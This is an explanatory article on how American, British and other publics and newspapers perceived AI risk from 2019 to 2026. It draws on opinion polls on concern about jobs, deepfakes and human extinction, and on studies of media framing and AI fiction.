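# Public and media perception of AI risk, 2019–2025

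## What did the press and the public think of AI risk in 2019?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease. Between 2019 and 2025, many journalists, commentators and members of the public came to see building the most capable AI systems as dangerous, and some came to see the companies building them as reckless. The evidence for this change comes from opinion polls and studies of newspaper articles. Most of it is from the United States and Britain, and opinion elsewhere may have moved differently.

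Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time, and the work of building them. Some worries about it concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. These worries are usually about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Others concern immediate risks, the harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as job loss, bias, false information and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or pictures of real people).

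Polls on these subjects are easy to misread because they measure different things. Concern is what people report when a pollster asks whether a named danger worries them. Salience is how readily people think of a danger without prompting, and how high they rank it. Someone who truthfully tells a pollster that AI might end humanity, then doesn't think about it again for a year, has concern with very little salience. Judgments of a company's conduct are separate from both, since people can trust or distrust Google or Facebook whether or not they think AI is dangerous.

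Journalism researchers describe two ways that news coverage can shape public opinion, including opinion about AI risk. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which subjects people think are important. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which affects how readers see it. For example, a newspaper can present the same new AI system as a product launch or as a threat to jobs.

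### What Americans told pollsters

The most complete account of American opinion at the start of the period is *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which reports a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 adults. The survey found cautious approval. After reading a short definition of AI with some examples of its uses, 41% supported developing it, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. Support was higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%).

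In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", and only 6% disagreed. People can agree with this without being alarmed, just as they can want aircraft to be carefully managed and still be happy to fly. Europeans answered similarly in 2017, when 88% of respondents across the European Union agreed.

How people rated AI against other dangers is a better guide to its salience. Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five of fifteen potential global risks and asked how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad it would be. Respondents placed harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less severe risks, close to harmful consequences of synthetic biology. Of those asked about each risk, about 28% put the chance of serious harm from AI above 60%, while 63% said the same of major natural disasters. Some 35% expected the damage from AI to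 be severe or catastrophic, compared with 69% for weapons of mass destruction.

Zhang and Dafoe offered two possible explanations for this result. The average American may not have regarded AI as a substantial global risk, or Americans may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. To support the second explanation, Zhang and Dafoe cited a later question about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Of the respondents, 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Only 26% expected the effect to be good on balance or better.

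The median respondent also gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, which makes the second reading harder to accept. If these answers are taken at face value, many Americans thought it about as likely as not that machines would outdo them at nearly all work within ten years, and a third expected harm from this, yet AI still came near the bottom of their list of risks for those ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect the harm to come some years after the machines. It seems at least as likely that most respondents had no settled view, since only 36% of those asked knew that Google Search uses AI.

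Polls found much more concern when they named the extreme danger outright. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) catalogues a 2017 poll by the firm Morning Consult in which 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. In the same poll, 51% supported AI research. Many respondents probably just agreed with the statement they were given, since it is hard to believe that half of Americans ranked AI above nuclear war in 2017, given how they rated the two a year later. When the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked in 2018 whether AI was a threat to humans, 32% said it was, 24% said it was not, and 44% said neither. The catalogue contains no American survey from 2019, so the 2018 figures serve as the baseline for that year.

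In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 44% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, slightly less than for university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). More people trusted technology companies (41%) than the federal government (26%) to manage the technology. Facebook, however, ranked last of all the organisations listed, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it as a developer of AI. This probably had little to do with AI, since another 2018 poll had found that Americans trusted Facebook less than Apple, Google or Amazon to protect their personal information. The questionnaire included a description of OpenAI, which would later release ChatGPT, for respondents who might not know it.

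### What the newspapers printed

Press coverage of AI at the time was mostly optimistic. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in total, and found some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid online workers to rate each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and to identify the hopes and fears it expressed. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of every kind rose sharply after 2009.

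The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but it started near zero. Workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, even under a lenient rule that counted a mention if one of three workers marked it.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) has a broader base than a study of a single newspaper. It covers 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in *USA Today*, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post*, though most came from the *New York Times*. Chuan, Tsai and Cho used content analysis, which sorts articles into categories by fixed rules and counts them, and trained three graduate students to code each article.

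About 35% of the articles were mainly about business and the economy, 24% about science and technology, and 12% about politics and policy. People from companies appeared as sources in 65% of the articles, and scientists in 29%. Even so, the coverage of risks and benefits was fairly balanced, with 53% of articles mentioning at least one benefit and 48% at least one risk. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's own shortcomings, lost jobs and lost privacy.

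Some 34 of the 399 articles had the threat from AI as their main topic, and even these were generally vague. The coders scored how specifically each article discussed each risk and benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, job loss and privacy scored higher than any of the benefits, while threats to human existence and AI running out of control scored low.

Ethics came up in 8.1% of the sampled articles from 2017 and 26.8% of those from 2018, a rise from about 10 articles to about 38. Negative articles also became more common in 2018. Chuan and colleagues thought the discussion of ethics was rather superficial, since most of these articles only raised a general question about privacy or misuse in the opening or closing paragraph.

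The public's main concerns about AI matched this coverage, but the coverage may not have caused them. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents about thirteen problems with AI. Respondents rated surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks and data privacy as both the most likely and the most important, and Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering these heavily at the time. Respondents thought a failure of critical AI systems that killed a tenth of humanity or more was less likely. Media coverage could have influenced which problems people considered important, an effect known as agenda-setting, but editors and readers could also have been responding to the same events. Chuan and colleagues explicitly declined to assume that coverage causes opinion.

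### Where the images of dangerous AI came from

Newspapers rarely explained how AI could be an existential risk, but people had many images of it from fiction. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which drew on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, traced stories of intelligent machines back to the golden attendants of the smith god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for stories in which a creature turns on its maker. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters.

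Not all of the older stories were about rebellion. In *The Machine*, which John W. Campbell published under a pseudonym in 1935, a people build a thinking machine and set it to design better versions of itself. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) recounts how the resulting machine looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence and their ability to fend for themselves, and how it finally leaves the planet for their own good. The story includes both self-improving AI and human enfeeblement, which were common themes in the later debate.

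Newspapers took up the theme when the first computers appeared. After the Second World War, according to Oxford University Press (2018), the British press speculated that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products", or survive as button-pushers under an "aristocracy of super-minds". An early machine designed by the mathematician Alan Turing was described as "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

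For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear: a life without work, with becoming redundant; power over others, with an uprising by the machines; a much longer life, with losing one's humanity; and having every desire met, with people no longer needing each other. Whether a story shows the hope or the fear depends on whether humans keep control. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society's workshops, similarly found that control and its loss were recurring themes in films about AI.

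The workshops also produced some practical explanations for why frightening stories about AI dominate. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world is dull to read about. Studios finance films that resemble earlier successes. Newspapers short of time and advertising money use familiar pictures, which for British articles on AI safety meant the Terminator, the killer robot from the film series that began in 1984. The Royal Society worried that implausible humanoid robots would draw attention away from harder subjects, such as biased decisions by software.

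*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a British survey of 1,078 people about eight hopes and fears for AI. About 44% had come across the story of an AI uprising, compared with 55% for human redundancy and 53% for an easier life. The uprising story concerned 45% and excited 7%, and more people thought it likely to come true (30%) than unlikely (16%). However, the survey described this story mildly, as AI that "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which falls well short of extinction. A larger share, 51%, worried about over-reliance on machines and the loss of jobs and relationships to them.

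The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend, and a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots. Most respondents (62%) felt unable to influence how AI develops. One of them complained that governments were too weak to rein in "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

The evidence that films made people afraid of AI is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, only 14 respondents mentioned any fiction when they described AI, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. Better-off respondents knew the story of an AI uprising more often (47%) than poorer ones (39%), which surprised the researchers, given how often tabloids illustrate AI news with the Terminator. Men also knew it more often than women. Singler, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, observed that most AI fiction is written by and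 for young white men. Yet in the American survey, women were less likely than men to support building high-level machine intelligence (25% against 39%). That gap does not look like an effect of science fiction, although the comparison is weak because the two surveys covered different countries.

Scholars of the subject were more confident of the influence. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) is based on interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories about AI dominated and which were missing. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, in farming, deliveries or care of the elderly, and about what people might want from AI. They complained as much about technology companies overselling their products as about Hollywood.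 Almost all of them regarded superintelligence as a matter for fiction, two years before ChatGPT. As Chubb and colleagues acknowledged, these are experts' impressions of what the public hears, not measurements.

### How "existential risk" reached the press

The phrase "existential risk" entered the news separately, through universities and famous people. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a database for British newspaper articles that used the phrase and mentioned AI. The first was a cheerful *Daily Telegraph* piece from October 2007 about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku, whose guests included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2012 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It listed AI as a threat alongside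 climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology, and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to argue in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The same article said AI might end war, disease and poverty. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which warned of an "intelligence explosion" once machines cleverer than people begin to design machines of their own. "We humans are like small children playing with a bomb", he wrote. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By December the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described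 the media as "buzzing" with the idea and credited Musk, Hawking and Bostrom with drawing attention to it.

From 2015, Musk's name appeared more and more often in Nerlich's articles, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom. OpenAI first appeared that December, when the *Financial Times* reported that Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others had announced a billion-dollar non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, because they were worried about where the technology was heading.

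The press covered AI risk less than these quotations suggest. Nerlich's search found about 200 British articles between 2007 and June 2023, or roughly one a month across the whole national press, even including the surge in early 2023. The true number was higher, because a search for one phrase misses articles that mentioned only killer robots or the end of the human race, but AI risk was still a minor subject.

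*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) argued that prestigious people from other fields had shaped the image of AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, although their knowledge of AI was questionable. This is a largely fair description of who was quoted: Hawking and Rees were astrophysicists, Bostrom a philosopher and Musk an entrepreneur. It fits less well with Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors in the *Independent*, who had co-written a well-known textbook on AI. A warning can also be correct when it comes from someone outside the field. But the lack of AI expertise gave readers who wanted to dismiss the warnings a reason to do so, and prominent warnings from people who had built the systems mostly came later.

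Zhang and Dafoe's survey included a small test of whether warnings that quoted Musk or Hawking could change people's views. The researchers told respondents that the United States and China were starting an arms race in AI. Some then read a short article that warned of catastrophic war and quoted Musk, and they became slightly less willing to see their country invest more in military AI. Others read a similar warning that quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, and their views did not measurably change.

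## How far did public concern rise, and when?

The 2018 baseline comes from single polls, and later polls that asked different questions can't be used to measure how far opinion has moved since. Few pollsters have repeated the same question for long, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but three series are good enough to date the rise in concern.

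The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov, an online pollster, has asked Americans several times since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Since 2016 it has also asked people in Britain to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list that includes robots and AI.

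| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, US) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 5% |
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | 7% (February) |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 17% (mid-year) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) | – |
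| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% (March–April) | – |

Pew's samples are stronger than YouGov's because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults on 9–15 June 2025, and Pew surveyed another 3,488 on 22–28 June 2026. YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys and weights their answers to match the population. Most of its American polls on extinction had between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of three or four points, so a difference of two or three points between polls is weak evidence that opinion changed.

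### The jump in 2023

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the concerned share went up by 14 points. It moved by no more than two points between any other pair of consecutive surveys. Most of the 2023 increase came from people with mixed feelings. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36% between 2022 and 2023, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

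Even mild concern is enough for a respondent to count as more concerned than excited on Pew's question. Someone who dislikes automated customer service and sees nothing exciting in AI would qualify, without thinking that AI was dangerous in any larger sense. The series shows that the balance of feeling turned against AI in 2023, but not what people feared.

Pew first asked the question in 2021, so its series also can't show how opinion moved between the 2018 baseline and that year. In 2023, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, repeated a 2018 question asking Americans whether AI requires careful management. By GovAI's figures, agreement rose from 83% to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%. The second increase is more informative because overall agreement was already high in 2018 and had little room to grow. Two surveys five years apart can't show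 when the change happened, but they suggest that people who already wanted AI managed carefully came to feel more strongly about it.

### Concern about extinction, and a second rise in 2025

YouGov first asked about extinction by AI in early April 2023, days after an open letter had called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents had just answered a question that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks", which could have raised the figure. YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, moved the question about the letter to after the one about extinction, and first gave people the chance to say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

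The later readings fell and then recovered. YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023. Nanji reported in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* that the figure was 36% among 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025. YouGov (2025) then found 43% among 1,112 adult citizens on 27–30 June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% among 1,099 between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

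Sampling error alone can't explain the fall to 36% or the recovery, but it could explain the difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026. By the spring of 2026, then, Americans were about as concerned about extinction as they had been three years earlier. The share who were "very concerned" varied less, staying between 16% and 19% in April 2023, November 2023, June 2025 and spring 2026.

This series has no data from before the open letter, so it can't show a rise in 2023 like the one in Pew's. Concern may already have been high when the series began.

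Answers to other survey questions also became more negative in 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in the spring of 2026. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

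Pew's figure hardly changed over the same period, which seems to contradict this. That is probably because Pew's question doesn't measure how concerned people are. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and became much more so by 2025 would give the same answer both times. YouGov's volunteer panel may also explain part of the difference, although Quinnipiac's result makes it less likely that the second rise was specific to YouGov.

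People's view of AI's effect on society got worse, but American workers' concern about their own jobs stayed about the same. YouGov asked workers whether they were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay, and 35% were concerned in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026.

The extinction series can't be combined with polls that used different wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Much of the gap between that figure and YouGov's 45% from the spring probably comes from the wording rather than a surge in concern, because a "potential threat" is a much weaker idea than the end of the human race.

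### Younger and older adults

The flat national figure in Pew's series after 2023 hides changes in opposite directions. McClain and Park give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
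| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern jumped in all four age groups in 2023. Among adults under 30, it dipped slightly in 2024, then rose another 16 points in two years, and in 2026 a majority were mainly concerned for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell 12 points from its 2023 peak. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 19 points to four.

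Each age group is only part of the full sample, so its figures are less precise than the national ones. People also move between groups as they age, so someone who was 27 in 2021 was no longer in the youngest group by 2026. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise this large among the young.

Worry about jobs is a plausible reason for the rise in concern among under-30s. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years rose from 61% to 73%. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%. But the worry about jobs may not have caused the rise in concern, and could instead result from a general dislike of AI.

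In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that year, older people were more concerned than younger people. These results are compatible because an older person could be uneasy about AI in daily life but think extinction far-fetched, while a younger one could enjoy using AI and still find extinction believable. A single figure for "concern about AI" therefore can't show which generation was more worried.

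### Britain

The share of Britons who chose robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose only from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, but reached 17% by mid-2023. YouGov (2023) reported that AI was the only cause on the list that more people chose in 2023 than in February 2022. It still ranked far below nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did not hold down the share of respondents who chose AI in February 2022. Respondents can choose no more than three causes, so a surge in one can hide a change in another. Just after the invasion, the share who chose nuclear war was 61%, up from 43% about a month earlier, but YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged from January.

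In 2023, more Britons named AI when asked what might end humanity, but the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%.

A second British question shows that attitudes had begun to shift earlier. YouGov also asked whether the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support was 27% in 2016, 44% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. The first 17 points of that rise came before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and were the largest change for any threat on YouGov's list. The Covid-19 pandemic may have made people keener on planning for disasters in general, but this can't be the whole explanation, since over the same period support rose by only six points for climate change plans and three for nuclear war plans.

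YouGov polled 2,225 British adults about extinction again on 20–21 January 2025. Field's (2025) *Likelihood of various human extinction events* lists the poll but gives no results. The nearest later comparison is an American poll from 14–16 August 2025, in which YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three causes of extinction. Robots or AI were chosen by 16%, almost the same share as in Britain two years before. On AI more generally, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported in July 2026 that British adults increasingly believed that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

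### Other countries

Americans are among the most concerned people in the world about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared answers to Pew's question about AI in daily life across 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "more excited" was not the most common answer in any of them.

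The age gap was much wider in some countries than in the United States. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In Britain, the notable difference was by sex, with 47% of women and 32% of men mainly concerned.

In many of these countries, people who knew more about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In American polls about extinction, however, people who knew more about AI or used it more often were more concerned. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with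 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users tend to be younger, which may explain part of the difference. It could also be that people who believe AI is powerful expect more from it, both good and bad.

This comparison covers a single year, so it can't show whether concern in Italy or Brazil rose, as it did in the United States, or had always been high.

### Republicans and Democrats

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to the news site Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025, the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats. The Ohio news site Mahoning Matters reported 46% for Democrats in 2023, so Republicans must have been at roughly 60%. The gap therefore closed mainly because Republican concern fell by about 10 points, while Democratic concern rose by about 5.

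Since then the gap seems to have reopened, with liberals now more worried than conservatives. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates became much less concerned, the national figure has probably now passed its 2023 level. In another poll that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

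The change of president in January 2025 may be part of the reason. Each party was the more concerned one while the other held the White House, and people may trust a new technology less when the other party is in charge of it. None of these polls tests that explanation, and the comparison between parties also depends on the question. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three causes of extinction, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%). Over half of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

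### What the timing can show

The American and British series both show a large change in opinion between 2022 and 2023. The pollsters used different questions and different kinds of sample, so the change is very unlikely to be an artefact of one survey. It is much harder to tell from the dates what caused it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew ran its 2022 survey in mid-December and still found only 38% mainly concerned, so the launch had no large immediate effect. Its next survey, in the summer of 2023, found 52%. Between the two surveys, millions of people tried the chatbot, the open letter called for a pause, a second public statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers wrote far more about AI. The two surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

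Even monthly polls might not have cleanly separated the effects of the new AI systems from those of the letter, because the two were not independent. The signatories were reacting to the systems, and journalists covered both together. If ChatGPT had failed, the letter might never have been written, or might have received little coverage.

Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 16 among those aged 65 and over. The older group was probably the least likely to have tried a chatbot. If using ChatGPT had been the main source of the concern, concern should have risen most among the young, so news and conversation probably caused much of the increase. This is weak evidence, since different age groups could have become concerned by similar amounts for different reasons.

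Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Former employees' best-known accusations against AI companies came in 2024, and the most prominent books and forecasts about superintelligence came in 2025. Neither can explain a jump in 2023, and Pew's national figure did not rise after them. They could have contributed to the second rise, which appears in other survey questions, but the dates fit only partly. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points, and six of those points came by March 2025, before that year's best-known forecast and books appeared.

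## What are people afraid of, and how many fear extinction?

Pew's yearly question shows that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but not what they fear. In polls about particular dangers, people worry most about immediate risks, especially job losses. The share who fear extinction ranges from under a tenth to well over half across these polls.

### Jobs, deepfakes and dependence

The largest survey of specific fears comes from Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude. In November and December 2025, YouGov showed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over a list of 20 possible harms from AI and asked how worried they were about each. Job loss came first, with 64% worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their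 jobs*. Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they were at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five answers. Even with this low threshold, only the top three harms worried a majority of respondents.

Other pollsters find that about seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs or worry that it will. McClain and Park report that when Pew asked in June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% expected fewer job opportunities. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 71% of 4,446 adults polled for Reuters were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

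In August 2025, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about its effect on their current job.

In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss (54%) than people who never used it (70%). Daily users may have seen what AI can't do, or they may already have been more optimistic. The 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm listed, including rogue AI. But in YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users were more concerned about extinction than others were. The questions were different, and the heaviest users in late 2025 may also have been different kinds of people from the frequent users of 2023.

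In the Ipsos poll, even more people worried about politics than about jobs, and 77% were concerned that AI could stir up political chaos. Lange and Alper, reporting the poll for Reuters, connected this to realistic fake videos. The month before, President Donald Trump had posted one that showed Barack Obama being arrested. However, according to Government Technology's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity*, the question was about chaos "caused by U.S. rivals", so some respondents may have been thinking more of foreign governments than of AI.

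In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), 76% said it was extremely or very important to know whether a picture, video or text came from AI or a person, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. Futurism reported that deepfakes were the top concern, at 64%, in a 2025 poll of Californians by the advocacy group TechEquity. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that voters in every group worried about fakes and false information, particularly women and older people.

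In the same Pew survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. When asked about creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make people worse at it and 16% expected it to make them better. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. Younger adults use AI more often than older ones but were more pessimistic about it. Among those under 30, 61% expected creative thinking to suffer, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. In the Ipsos poll, two-thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions.

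The fear of dependence seems to be mainly about other people or the future. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

Nearly all of these figures come from questions that named the danger, and the ranking of fears changes when people describe the danger themselves. Pew Research Center asked 1,515 of the Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high (57% of Americans) to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less thoughtful (22%). Another 11% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, and 11% mentioned scams, hacking and other misuse. Only 9% mentioned job loss, and the same share mentioned AI taking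 over.

Most people say they are worried about jobs when a pollster asks, but few give job losses as their main reason for thinking AI is dangerous. The respondents who mentioned AI taking over make up about 5% of all adults, and some of them may not have meant extinction.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is asked, as four American polls from 2023 show. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without suggesting any. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll in which the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to choose the most likely cause from a list. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human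 race. In the fourth poll, described in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, voters were asked about a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published that May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

| What people had to do | Poll | Result |
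|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| List three possible causes, unprompted | Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 12% named AI |
| Rate their concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Agree or disagree that the risk should be a global priority | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% agreed |

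The first three polls took place in the same month, so opinion can't have changed enough to explain this range. A similar gap appeared within a single week of August 2025, when 16% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list of causes of extinction and 58% told Ipsos that AI could risk the future of humankind. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concluded that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

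Few people pick AI when they must choose only one danger from a list, because someone who thinks AI might well end humanity will still choose nuclear war if they think it is more likely to. In Elsey and Moss's poll, 42% chose nuclear war, and AI also came behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. The figure for AI is higher when people can choose more than one danger, as in YouGov's polls.

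Elsey and Moss also asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without making them weigh it against other dangers. 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty years, though the most common answer was "not at all likely". YouGov set no time limit, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Some of those people were probably thinking of the distant future, and people may also choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

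The question about concern is harder to interpret because, as Elsey and Moss pointed out, people could take it to mean how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. When they asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all. Many of the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction therefore probably spend little time worrying about it. Elsey and Moss also found that worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting extinction. They suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity.

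YouGov's other results show that people readily express concern when a pollster names a threat. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats on the list. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

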